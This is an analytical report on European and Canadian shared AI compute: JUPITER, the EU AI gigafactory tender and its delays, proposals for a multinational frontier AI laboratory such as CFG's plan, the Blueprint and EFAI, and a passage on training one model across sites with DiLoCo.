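JUPITER was the first European supercomputer to reach an exaflop, or 10^18 operations per second, and it ranks fifth in the world on the TOP500 list, according to Clubic's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*. The TOP500 measures speed with 64-bit numbers, which scientists need for things like climate simulations. AI training uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and JUPITER's peak speed with 16-bit numbers is about 24 times higher. Many companies don't submit their machines to the TOP500, so it is a poor guide to who leads in AI.

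The table compares JUPITER with xAI's Colossus 2, which had about 1.1 million H100 equivalents in November 2026. It assumes that each machine does nothing else and reaches 40% of its peak speed with 16-bit numbers.

| Training run | Compute | JUPITER | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B | 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 6 hours | 8 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 4 days | 2 hours |
| Example run | 10^26 FLOP | 4 months | under 3 days |
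| GPT-6 Astra (reported) | nearly 10^27 FLOP | over 3 years | under 4 weeks |

European universities and companies used only 400 H100 GPUs on MareNostrum 5, EuroHPC's machine in Barcelona, to train EuroLLM-9B, a language model for all the EU's official languages. No well-known language model seems to have been trained yet on EuroHPC's JUPITER, which opened in September 2025, so the network's best-known models come from older machines.

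Hardware alone doesn't explain why these models are so small, since JUPITER could in principle repeat DeepSeek's run in less than a week. But a developer also needs compute for experiments, probably several times as much as for the final run, and has to apply for it alongside astronomers, chemists and climate scientists. A run of 10^26 FLOP would use all of JUPITER for four months, and EuroHPC controls only half of the machine's time.

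### The gigafactory plan

In February 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a €20 billion fund for four or five much larger sites, called AI gigafactories, with about 100,000 AI chips each. Techzine's *EU's €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash* reports 76 bids for 60 sites in 16 countries, and BeBeez, a financial news site, adds that the bidders expected to buy at least three million chips. These bids were non-binding expressions of interest.

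| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Von der Leyen announces the plan |
| June 2025 | 76 expressions of interest |
| Late 2025 | First planned date for the formal call, which the Commission misses |
| January 2026 | A change to EuroHPC's regulation lets it support gigafactories |
| 30 July 2026 | EuroHPC opens the call, with bids due on 12 November |
| October 2026 | Deadline moves to 3 December |
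| 5 November 2026 | Deadline for medium-sized sites moves to 4 February 2027 |
| Late November 2026 | Deadline for large sites moves to 30 December |

The plan is now for up to seven sites in two sizes. National governments must at least match the EU's funding. The minimum requirements below are from EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), with chips counted in H100 equivalents.

| | Medium site | Large site |
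|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| Chips in phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Chips in phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Power for computing in phase 2 | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money per site, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site, phase 2 | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

For all seven sites, the EU would pay €1 billion in phase 1 and up to €4 billion in phase 2. National governments would match this, bringing total public funding to up to €10 billion, and the Commission hopes companies will contribute at least €20 billion.

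EuroHPC and the national governments promise to buy computing time from a company for five years at an agreed price, and they start paying when its site opens. The company can show this promise to its bank, but it has to find the money for the building and chips itself. This protects taxpayers if the site never opens, but leaves the company with most of the risk.

Governments buy computing time partly to develop models and partly to run finished ones. Running finished models is more useful to a hospital or a small company without AI specialists. Eighteen EU countries have signed up to buy time. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*, France, Poland, Finland, Denmark and the Czech Republic are candidates to host medium-sized sites, while Germany, Spain, Italy, Greece and Portugal are seeking to host large ones.

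EuroHPC expects to choose the winners in early 2027, and they then have up to 18 months to open phase 1. A winner that signs its contract in mid-2027 could open its site as late as the end of 2028. Phase 2 can begin only when the EU's next budget funds it, and the builders then have another year. The full 100,000 chips may therefore not be running before 2029.

### What held up the gigafactories

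Some of the delay was procedural. EuroHPC had no mandate for gigafactories until its regulation changed in January 2026. In November it gave bidders for medium sites two more months because governments needed time to approve their share of the funding, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). For large sites, El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* says the latest extension gives bidders more time to prepare.

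Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports that EuroHPC had received no bids before the October extension. This was less worrying than it sounds because the deadline was still three weeks away and companies tend to submit large bids at the last moment. But interest had clearly shrunk. By June, only about ten of the original 70 or so companies were likely to bid, according to Clubic's *Pourquoi l'Europe mise gros sur ses futures gigafactories d'IA*. In early December, Presse Augsburg's *Bericht* cited a Handelsblatt story that Vodafone and the cloud company Ionos had left a bid by the German builder Hochtief.

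Money is one reason for the hesitation. Only the €1 billion for phase 1 is firm. The other €4 billion depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments haven't agreed on. Bidders also complain that the advertised 34% public share applies only to computing equipment, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. If this equipment makes up about three-quarters of a site's capital cost, public money covers around a quarter of that capital cost, before counting electricity and staff.

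The public share of the cost falls much further for an ambitious project, because the payments also have fixed ceilings. AION, a French group that includes the telecoms companies Iliad and Orange, plans a site with 288,000 H100 equivalents for more than €10 billion. France is in the group for medium sites and has promised €100 million. Together with the EU's €100 million, firm public support would cover about 2% of AION's planned cost. Even if phase 2 received its maximum funding with equal matching, public support would stay below 10%.

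Bidders also doubt that they would find enough customers. Few European companies train large models, and the best known, the French developer Mistral, is building its own data centres. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called the programme's country-by-country design "completely stupid" and wants a much more ambitious European one. Deutsche Telekom's chief executive asked for guaranteed demand from industry and government before taking part.

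AI chips have plenty of customers. Rents for H100s rose sharply during 2026, and Anthropic paid well above its usual prices for capacity at short notice. A European site could presumably rent its chips to American companies. The tender rules allow this, and they exempt the services that such customers run on their share of the chips from many of the sovereignty conditions. Demand from the Europeans for whom the Commission designed the programme is doubtful. A gigafactory filled with American customers might be profitable but do little for European independence.

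The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, answered the doubts about demand by saying the plan is "not just about raw compute power, it's about sovereign compute". A European company has to lead each project, and the data that the site itself handles must stay in the EU and under EU law. This could matter a lot to a hospital or a defence company. But all the bids known in June planned to use Nvidia chips, and 18 members of the European Parliament have warned about relying on a single supplier. The Commission has since signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, all American companies. So even if European law can protect the data from American courts, Europe would still depend on the US government to license the next generation of chips.

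Industry experts who spoke to Fakti.bg's source also objected to splitting computing resources equally between training models and using them, and put actual demand at 30% for training and 70% for use. The problem seems smaller than it sounds, because the split in the tender rules covers only the time that public authorities buy, and later contracts can change it. Operators can sell the remaining time however they like.

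The time limit may be harder to deal with. Carnegie's researchers estimate that getting power to a site in Germany takes 42 months, so a winning bidder with an 18-month deadline would need a site where permits and a grid connection were already well advanced. Key4biz's *Gigafactory AI, più che le città si candidano le partecipate di Stato* names the deadline and the capacity of the national grid as the main challenges for Italy's bid.

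One group hopes to get around local power limits by building in several countries. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* reports that the telecoms companies Telia and Nokia and three partners plan linked sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. The tender rules still require at least one site in such a project to reach 75,000 H100 equivalents. Links between sites can balance the workload and provide backup, but training a single model across them is harder.

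### What Canada gives and gets

Canada and the EU had been moving towards shared compute for at least a year before Canada joined EuroHPC. The Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025) mentions the EU's AI factories and gigafactories alongside Canada's compute strategy. Canada joined at a summit in Montréal the following October.

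Canadian researchers and companies can now apply for time on JUPITER and the other machines, and join EuroHPC's research projects. They should also be able to use the gigafactories when they open. Canada's own fastest computer ranks 95th in the TOP500. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called the agreement "access to a compute power no one can build alone", according to BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*.

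For now, Canada's entry into EuroHPC adds users to the network but no supercomputers, and its financial contribution is small. Canada pays €99.3 million over four years to take part in Horizon Europe, the EU research programme that provides some of EuroHPC's money. That is about €25 million a year, equal to 2% of EuroHPC's average annual budget, and only part of it can reach EuroHPC.

That could change with the public AI supercomputer that Canada is planning to build for C$890 million, roughly the cost of JUPITER. Solomon told BetaKit that Canada would be open to including the machine in the European network, but the government won't name the organisation that will lead the project until early 2027.

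The EU also hopes to benefit from Canada's AI industry. Von der Leyen said combining it with European computing capacity would help both sides develop competitive and secure AI, according to UA.News' *Canada to join EU supercomputer network*. Some of this combination is happening anyway, as the Canadian developer Cohere is effectively taking over Aleph Alpha, a leading German AI company.

The arrangement doesn't use Canada's hydroelectric power, which Carnegie's researchers consider one of the country's main attractions for data centres. Gigafactories have to be in EU countries, so Canada can't host one even if it could supply power sooner.

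### Whether sharing on this scale is enough

Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, called shared compute one of the most obvious things middle powers could do together in the near term. But he said it doesn't yet reduce their dependence on the United States, where companies are building clusters of a gigawatt or more.

The planned numbers support his view. At their minimum sizes, the seven gigafactories together would have 600,000 H100 equivalents, a little over half of what Colossus 2 has now. They would have 930 MW of power for computing, compared with Colossus 2's 946 MW. Newer chips do more work per watt, and at AION's planned ratio of computing to power, 930 MW could run about 1.3 million H100 equivalents. But those would be spread over seven sites and several owners, probably in 2029 or later. Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion will have 3.7 million at one site in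 January 2028.

Others question whether Europe should try to match the American sites. Kleine Zeitung's *Debatte um KI-Gigafactories* reports that Andreas Weiss, who heads the German internet industry association Eco, prefers smaller data centres that can grow with demand. The Dutch government dropped its own gigafactory plan for much the same reason. Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian member of the European Parliament, wants Europe to concentrate on industrial uses of AI, where it has strengths, rather than try to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic in language models.

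Researchers, start-ups and public services can do a lot with less computing power than frontier models require. A grant of 50,000 chip-hours, for example, is about 2% of what DeepSeek-V3's final training run used. That is far too little to build a leading model, but plenty to adapt an existing one to a language or a branch of medicine.

Running models for the public also looks feasible. If a chatbot's answer takes one second of an H100's time, JUPITER's chips could produce about 2 billion answers a day, or more than four for each person in the EU. In practice, JUPITER would need spare capacity for busy hours, and agents use much more computing time than chatbots. An extreme example is a simulated cyberattack that costs as much as 43 hours of H100 time. JUPITER could run only about 13,000 of those a day.

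This answers Leicht only in part, because he was talking about dependence. A European hospital could run an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 on a European computer, and no foreign company could switch it off. But a hospital that needs a model as good as the best American ones still has to rent access from an American developer. More supercomputers like JUPITER wouldn't change that unless someone in Europe used them to train a comparable model, which is why some researchers propose a joint laboratory, often called a "CERN for AI", alongside the shared machines.

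## Proposals for a joint laboratory to build frontier models

Twelve European countries founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954, partly because the largest accelerators had become too expensive for any one of them. Supporters of a "CERN for AI" think the same has happened with frontier models. *Building CERN for AI*, published by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in January 2025, contains a detailed plan for a European institution. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue for a partnership of middle powers that could extend well beyond Europe. Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, is one of the paper's 29 authors.

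### The European design

CFG estimates that the institution would need €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. The EU, member countries and companies would pay most of this, and the institution would earn some money by licensing technology and renting out compute. The first members would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, plus partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Most researchers would work at one main site, and the chips would be at one to five other sites.

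The budget is €10–12 billion a year, roughly eight times CERN's. But Anthropic alone spent nearly as much on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's campus at Abilene, with the equivalent of about a million H100s, had cost $31.2 billion by November. If the European institution spent half its budget on data centres at similar prices, it would get a little over 500,000 H100 equivalents. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, these would take about two months to perform 10^27 FLOP, roughly the compute that went into GPT-6 Astra. The budget would therefore pay for a frontier model by 2026 standards. Staying at the frontier would cost much more, since OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year.

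Under CFG's plan, the institution's researchers would first study how models arrive at their answers and how to make them reliable, then build the most promising ideas into large systems. CFG doesn't expect the institution to compete with OpenAI from the start. The plan borrows from ARPA, the American defence research agency that funded the forerunner of the internet. ARPA gives programme directors wide freedom to pay teams at universities and companies. The European version would also have its own permanent teams, because secrets are hard to protect when dozens of outside groups share them, and because people building one large system need to exchange ideas constantly.

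A board of member countries would make the final decisions. Two expert boards would advise it, one on the institution's mission and the other on scaling up and releasing its systems. Countries that joined later could enter at a lower tier, presumably with less access to sensitive technology. Companies would work with the institution from the start so that they could turn its research into products.

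Legally, the institution would be a joint undertaking like EuroHPC, set up under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). A legal analysis commissioned by CFG found that this would combine public accountability with the flexibility of a start-up. EuroHPC's record on flexibility is mixed, since it waited eleven months for the legal change that let it support the AI gigafactories.

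### Dependency or weakness

Abecassis and colleagues think countries without frontier models face a choice between two bad outcomes, which the Blueprint calls dependency and weakness. If they rely on American or Chinese models, the supplier can raise prices, copy their data, keep the best versions for itself or cut them off. If they avoid these models, their companies and armed forces fall behind those that use them.

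An example of dependency came seven months later, in June 2026, when the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company took both offline on 12 June to comply, though it disagreed that the government's security concern justified this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). Any European business that had built a product on either model would have had to switch to another.

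The G7 countries responded by discussing a "trusted partners" scheme that would give approved countries or companies access to advanced American models. French President Emmanuel Macron argues in Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that the US has its own reason to agree, since nobody would buy American AI that could be shut off at any moment. Such a deal would cost far less than a laboratory, but it would depend on the US government keeping its word.

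The Blueprint compares four ways for a middle power to get frontier AI.

| Strategy | Capability | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy access to closed models | Several months behind | The supplier can restrict or end access | Low at first |
| Use open-weight models | More than six months behind | Better, but some foreign dependence remains | Low |
| Support a national company | Behind, because each country works alone | Partial, and foreign investors may own much of the company | High for every country |
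| Join a multinational partnership | At the frontier, if members pool enough and choose well | Members control the model together | Shared |

The comparison makes the partnership look better than it should, because the first three rows describe things countries already do, with their known defects, while the last describes an institution that doesn't exist yet, on the assumption that it would work. If the partnership fell behind, it would be much like the national companies in the third row, except that more governments would have to agree on a response.

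Open-weight models are probably a joint laboratory's toughest competition, since no foreign supplier can switch them off. Abecassis and colleagues reply that some licences forbid military or commercial uses, and that governments will probably stop companies from releasing models once these become dangerous enough. The second point is a good reason not to count on free models forever. Until then, though, the laboratory's model has to be better than the best one anyone can download. If it were worse than the successors of China's Kimi K3, the laboratory's members would have spent billions when they could have had a better model for free, although some governments might still pay for a model whose training they can inspect.

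### Why training costs are worth sharing

The economic case for the partnership rests on the fixed cost of training, which members can split while each pays for its own inference.

Suppose ten equally large countries each want a frontier model. Research and training cost $10 billion a year, and each country spends another $1 billion on inference.

| Arrangement | Yearly cost per country |
|---|---|
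| Each country works alone | $11 billion |
| All ten share research and training | $2 billion |
| Same, but the joint laboratory's research and training cost 50% more | $2.5 billion |

Even a wasteful joint laboratory is therefore much cheaper than ten national ones, so its members can tolerate a fair amount of bureaucracy. Slowness is a bigger problem. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate, a laboratory whose methods are a year out of date needs six times as many chips to match its competitors.

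Abecassis and colleagues projected the cost of the leading training run and of the hardware in the leading cluster. They started from $480 million for Grok 4's run and $3 billion for a cluster, and assumed that run costs would keep growing 2.4-fold a year and cluster costs 1.9-fold.

| Year | Leading training run | Leading cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
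| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

The figure for a 2026 run is consistent with rental prices. At $2 to $3 per H100-hour, renting the compute for 10^27 FLOP costs $1.4 billion to $2.1 billion, including the owner's profit. The Blueprint cites a much higher forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, who expected runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026.

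The cluster figure is harder to judge. GPT-6 Astra trained on about 100,000 Blackwell chips, which would fill two buildings like those at Abilene. They would cost around $6 billion without the buildings, very close to the Blueprint's projection for 2026. But the whole Abilene campus has eight such buildings, and its hardware probably cost more than the $20.6 billion projected for 2028. The Blueprint's numbers therefore fit a developer that wants enough chips for one training run, while the leading companies want many times that to serve users and run experiments.

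### How far the pooled chips would go

In October 2025, Abecassis and colleagues counted 79,000 H100 equivalents in the G7 countries other than the United States (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan). The United States had 1,079,000 and China had 231,000. The table shows how long different pools of chips would take to finish a training run if they did nothing else and averaged 40% of their peak speed with 16-bit numbers.

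| Pool of chips | H100 equivalents | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER in Germany | 24,000 | 4 months | over 3 years |
| Six G7 countries, Blueprint count | 79,000 | 37 days | 1 year |
| Seven EU gigafactories at minimum size | 600,000 | 5 days | 7 weeks |
| Six G7 countries, rough estimate for the end of 2025 | 1 million | 3 days | 4 weeks |

By the Blueprint's count, the six countries would need all their known AI chips for a year to match a single American training run of 2026, leaving none for users or experiments. If they used a quarter of the chips for the final run, still a larger share than OpenAI uses, the run would take four years.

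However, the count comes from Epoch AI's list of known clusters, which leaves out most of the world's AI chips. The last row of the table assumes that the six countries have 7% as much compute as the United States, as in the Blueprint, and applies that ratio to the roughly 14 million H100 equivalents in the United States at the end of 2025. The result could easily be wrong by half. Epoch AI's newer data also set an upper limit, because all countries other than the United States, China and India together have only about 3.3 million H100 equivalents, including those in the large data centres in Malaysia and the Gulf.

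Governments can't simply pool the million H100 equivalents. Many of them belong to American cloud companies, and a joint laboratory would have to rent them at the market price. Abecassis and colleagues accept renting at first but advise against relying on it, because the foreign owner could cut off access or tamper with the work. The machines that governments can allocate directly are closer in scale to JUPITER.

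The Blueprint expected five gigafactories to add at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. The full sites may not run before 2029, and governments will buy only part of the computing time.

The 10^26 column has become more relevant since the Blueprint came out, because most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less compute than that. A run of that size would take about five months on a quarter of the 79,000 chips, so the pool is large enough to match the training compute of some very good models. The partnership would still need methods as efficient as Anthropic's, which Anthropic found with a huge budget for experiments. Abecassis and colleagues hope to avoid needing such a budget by pursuing new research directions. They cite DeepSeek as proof that cleverness can replace some spending, though DeepSeek could build on the published work of larger developers.

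The partnership would still need American chips, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in their notes. A joint model would protect its members against an order like the one in June 2026, because nobody could take a finished model away from them, but the US government could still refuse to license the chips for the next one.

### A partnership led by the United States

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposed in 2025 that the United States and its allies run frontier training together with private companies. Belfield argues that such a project would be more legitimate and secure than one led by a single company or country, and less likely to lead to conflict or misuse.

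| | CFG | Abecassis and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | European countries, Canada | Middle powers | The United States and its allies |
| Compute | Sites the institution builds | Members' existing machines, then new ones | Presumably mostly American |
| Main aim | Trustworthy AI | Independence and a place at the frontier | Safer frontier development |

Including the United States would solve the shortage of chips immediately, and Belfield's cost estimates suggest that its participation would become more important over time. The estimates, which Abecassis and colleagues quote beside their own, put the cost of a leading training run at $1 billion to $10 billion by 2028 and $10 billion to $100 billion by 2030. At the upper end, even a large group of middle powers would struggle to pay for one run a year.

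But the allies would still depend on Washington, and the June 2026 order shows how suddenly its policy can change. It is also unclear why American companies would join. They already have chips, customers and investors, and they would have to share their most valuable secrets with foreign governments. Belfield's plan probably requires Washington to put heavy pressure on the companies or pay them well. A laboratory without the United States needs only the consent of the countries that want it, so it could be built sooner.

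### What governments have promised so far

At the United Nations on 22 September 2026, Macron called for a "coalition of independents" that would pool computing capacity and investment to develop an open frontier model. Its members would be countries that don't want to become vassals of the United States or China, according to Boursorama's *Macron appelle à redonner toute sa place à l'ONU* (2026), which mentions no budget, date or partner country.

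Some of this began at a summit in Paris on 2 December, when Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission, to combine public compute with private investment in a research laboratory (Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026)). According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, a consortium of governments would collect the computing time and own the laboratory, a non-profit European company that would hire the researchers and choose the projects.

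| Announcement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Macron's open frontier model | A call to other countries |
| €800 million for EFAI over five years from AMD, Schwarz Digits and other companies | A pledge, partly in computing time and engineering help |
| 100 million GPU-hours a year for EFAI over five years | Governments are studying it |
| The consortium that would own the laboratory | In preparation |
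| Computing capacity from Mistral and ASML | Agreed, without a budget or timetable |
| Canadian access to EuroHPC's machines | Agreed in October |

The 100 million hours a year would keep about 11,400 chips busy around the clock. If the chips are as fast as H100s and run at 40% of their peak speed, they could perform about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP a year. A final training run that used a quarter of that would get about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly less than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 but eleven times as much as DeepSeek used for V3. Newer chips would do more per hour. Training a large model would also require the hours to come in large blocks on one big cluster, rather than being spread over many separate machines. Libnanews notes that the launch document doesn't identify the sites or each country's share.

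Renting the same amount of time on H100s would cost $200 million to $300 million a year, at $2 to $3 an hour. The private pledge averages €160 million a year, and Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* confirms that only some of it is money. Altogether, EFAI's yearly resources seem to be around a thirtieth of what CFG proposed.

EFAI's founders may not need as much, because they want to work on things other than larger chatbots, including models that predict how a physical scene will change, new training methods and tools for scientific research. This focus fits the Blueprint's advice to bet on new approaches, but it also means that EFAI isn't really offering the open frontier model Macron asked for in September. The founders favour open science but haven't decided what licences they would use for their models, or whether they would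 publish the parameters at all.

Eight companies made separate promises at the summit. Mistral and ASML agreed to develop European computing capacity for advanced models, and BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML agreed to create chip design centres, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). The French presidency says the companies' projects could add up to €150 billion a year to Europe's GDP by 2030–2035. Libnanews' *IA industrielle : huit groupes européens veulent concevoir leurs propres puces* notes that the summit's declaration doesn't break this figure down or give investment amounts. Macron said timelines and budgets were still open (UNN's *Europe no longer wants to depend on the US and China* (2026)).

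Canada isn't a founder of EFAI, although the consortium is meant to be open to other countries. Canada's firmest agreement with European partners is its entry into EuroHPC, which doesn't commit anyone to building a shared model. The Canadian developer Cohere's takeover of Germany's Aleph Alpha may bring Canadian and European model developers closer together than any treaty has, but it is a business deal and gives neither government a say in the models.

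### Finding researchers

Abecassis and colleagues argue that middle powers could "call home" much of the world's best talent. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 either come from a country other than the United States and China or work in one. The figure is accurate but is weak evidence of who would move. It includes people who left their home countries decades ago and have well-paid jobs in California. Researchers can also write influential, highly cited papers without ever having trained a model on 100,000 chips.

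Salaries would be a problem for a laboratory the size of EFAI. If the whole private contribution of €160 million a year were cash and all of it went to salaries, it would cover 320 people at €500,000 each. Leading American companies can offer their best researchers far more than that.

The reply is that researchers care about more than pay. Many worry about secretive companies building very powerful systems, and some would presumably accept less pay to work on safety in a public institution. Abecassis and colleagues also mention Meta, which had plenty of chips and data but seems to have struggled because it lacked enough leading researchers. This supports their view that talent matters, but it also shows that a rich employer can fail to attract it. A joint laboratory might draw researchers if it started with a few well-known scientists and guaranteed compute, but probably wouldn't if it opened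 before these were in place.

### Keeping the model secret, or giving it away

Frontier developers rely more on trade secrets than on patents, so a careless employee of a member country could reveal years of work. CFG proposes keeping sensitive projects with in-house teams, which helps during development, but security gets harder once the model is finished.

The economic argument for the partnership depends on every country running its own inference, which requires each to hold a copy of the model's parameters. If each data centre independently has a 2% chance per year of having its copy stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year rises from 2% with one site to about 18% with ten. The partnership could instead run the model at a single site and let members connect to it, but the host country could then cut the others off, so they would be replacing one kind of dependency with another.

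Macron would publish the model, so nobody would have to guard it and no member could withhold it from another. But countries that paid nothing could use it too, which weakens the reason to join. Publication also can't be undone if the model turns out to have a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks. Abecassis and colleagues leave the founding members to decide whether to publish. It would be better to settle this before anyone pays, because countries seeking an exclusive industrial advantage would want a different laboratory from those seeking open science.

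### Another competitor, or an inspection agency

A successful joint laboratory would add another developer to the competition at the frontier. If that competition already pushes companies to release models before testing them properly, another competitor could increase the pressure. Macron's language at the Paris summit reinforced this concern. "We can win this race and we want to win this race," he said, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

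Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partnership wouldn't have to earn profits or win market share, so it could spend more time on safety and press companies to do the same. This is plausible for a laboratory that studies reliability and is content to stay somewhat behind. But the Blueprint also says that only frontier-competitive models would reduce members' dependency and weakness. A laboratory with that goal has to care about its competitors' release dates. Its members would struggle to explain to voters why they had spent billions on a model and then held it back while an American company sold a better one.

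Some people would prefer to start with an international agency that sets rules and checks that developers follow them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. Such an agency could in principle cover every developer's models, whereas a joint laboratory can make safe only the models it builds itself. Belfield's 2025 paper proposes both. Its international AI agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier models, and countries without a certificate couldn't import advanced chips.

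Macron has also asked for both. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports that, days after the UN speech, he called for an international organisation to prevent a few people from controlling the most capable models. At the G7 summit in June, OpenAI's Sam Altman had proposed an international forum that would set testing standards and assess risks.

An inspection agency would need the consent of the United States and China, where most frontier models are made, while a group of middle powers could found a laboratory without asking either. Inspections might prevent a catastrophe, but they would not help a European company that had lost access to the model it relied on. People who worry mainly about dangerous AI therefore have good reason to put the agency first, while those more concerned about American or Chinese control have more reason to want the laboratory. The strongest argument for creating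 both is that inspectors need to understand frontier training, and people who had trained models at a public laboratory would be well placed to check how others do it.

### Speed, sites and the lessons of CERN, Airbus and ITER

The EU's AI envoy said in late November that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026). EFAI expects to start work in the second quarter of 2027 (Telecompaper, *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*), when about a third of that time would have passed. Macron, EFAI's most prominent supporter, leaves office in May 2027. National procedures for joining the consortium could easily take longer than planned.

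Earlier joint projects differ enormously in how long they took.

| Project | Agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CERN | Convention signed in 1953 | First accelerator running in 1957 |
| Airbus | France and Germany agree to build an airliner in 1969 | First airliner in service in 1974, more deliveries than Boeing in 2003 |
| ITER, a fusion reactor in southern France | Treaty signed in 2006 | Research operations planned for 2034 |

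CERN is an encouraging precedent for governing a joint laboratory. Four places competed to host it, and the governments chose Geneva within months. Each member pays roughly in proportion to its national income and has one vote in the council, while the scientists run the laboratory. Abecassis and colleagues want a similar division between government oversight and independent management.

CERN's science is a less useful model. A frontier AI laboratory would have commercial rivals and military uses, and governments would want to keep some of its results secret. CERN's convention forbids military work and requires it to publish what it finds, and its results don't become obsolete when a competitor does something slightly better six months later. CERN has also never needed as much money a year as CFG has in mind.

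The usual cautionary example is ITER, an international project to build a fusion reactor. Its members spent about a year and a half deadlocked over whether to build it in France or Japan, and Japan gave way only in return for a larger share of jobs and contracts. Most members then contributed parts made at home instead of money, so that their own industries would benefit. Europe and South Korea both built sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel, and some of these didn't fit together accurately enough and needed repairs.

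An AI laboratory might face the same quarrel over sites. The Blueprint proposes a few core facilities, so not every member would host one. CFG's plan for up to five compute sites would let several governments show a benefit at home. Both are sensible compromises, although a country that gets neither the researchers nor the chips may doubt that its contribution is worth the money.

Still, ITER probably makes the prospects for a joint AI laboratory look worse than they are. ITER's engineers are building a machine no one has built before, mostly from custom parts. A joint AI laboratory can buy finished chips and rent a building. If a member delivers computing time late, the laboratory can rent replacement hours, because an hour on one H100 is much like an hour on another. Its technical uncertainty is in the research, where small teams can change direction within weeks.

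Airbus is the best example of Europeans catching up with an American leader in an expensive industry. It had government loans, a product that airlines wanted and partners willing to stay through decades of weak sales, but it still took 34 years to overtake Boeing. An airliner design sells for decades, so Airbus could learn slowly and still find customers for each aircraft. The Blueprint's partnership would have to learn much faster, since an AI model two years behind has few buyers.

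Airbus also spread the work among its partners, which kept their governments interested. Wings come from Wales and fuselage sections from Germany, and workers join many of them together in Toulouse. But in 2006, Airbus delayed its A380 by about two years because engineers in Germany and France had used incompatible design software and the wiring didn't fit. A training run would be harder to divide than an aircraft, whose parts can be built in separate factories, because chips in different countries would have to keep exchanging results while they work.

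## Training one model on computers in several countries

A joint laboratory wouldn't have to choose one country to host its chips if computers in several countries could train a single model together. Engineers can now train models this way over ordinary long-distance links, but the largest well-documented one used about a two-hundredth of the compute in the 10^26 FLOP example.

### What the sites have to send

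The simplest way to divide the work is to give each site a full copy of the model and part of every batch of data. Each site calculates an adjustment to every parameter, and the sites then average their adjustments so that all copies stay identical. Because there is one adjustment per parameter, the data each site sends is about as large as the model.

For a model with 10^12 parameters, at two bytes each, every site must send 2 terabytes per exchange. Over a link of 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) per second, this takes 160 seconds. With 100,000 H100s split between two sites and running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, a training step on a batch of 60 million tokens takes 9 seconds of computing. If the sites exchange adjustments after every step, the chips are idle about 95% of the time. If they exchange only once every 500 steps, the exchange adds an average of about 0.3 seconds per step,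 and the chips are idle less than 4% of the time.

Distance itself matters much less. A signal takes about 75 milliseconds to travel 7,400 km through fibre and back, which is negligible compared with 160 seconds. But distance does rule out splitting a single layer of the model between countries, because a layer takes around 120 microseconds and light travels only 24 km through fibre in that time.

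### DiLoCo and its successors

Exchanging less often means that each site has to train alone for a while. The best-known method for this is DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy for a fixed number of steps without contacting the others.
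3. Each site subtracts the old parameters from the new ones to find how far its copy has moved.
4. The sites average these movements and apply the result to the shared model.
5. Every site loads the new shared model and starts again.

Step 4 averages the sites' changes to each parameter, scales that average and adds momentum. If a parameter starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 1.10 and 1.20, the average change is 0.15. With commonly used settings, the software applies 70% of that change, which gives 1.105. It then adds 90% of the movement since the previous round as momentum, which in the first round brings the parameter to about 1.20.

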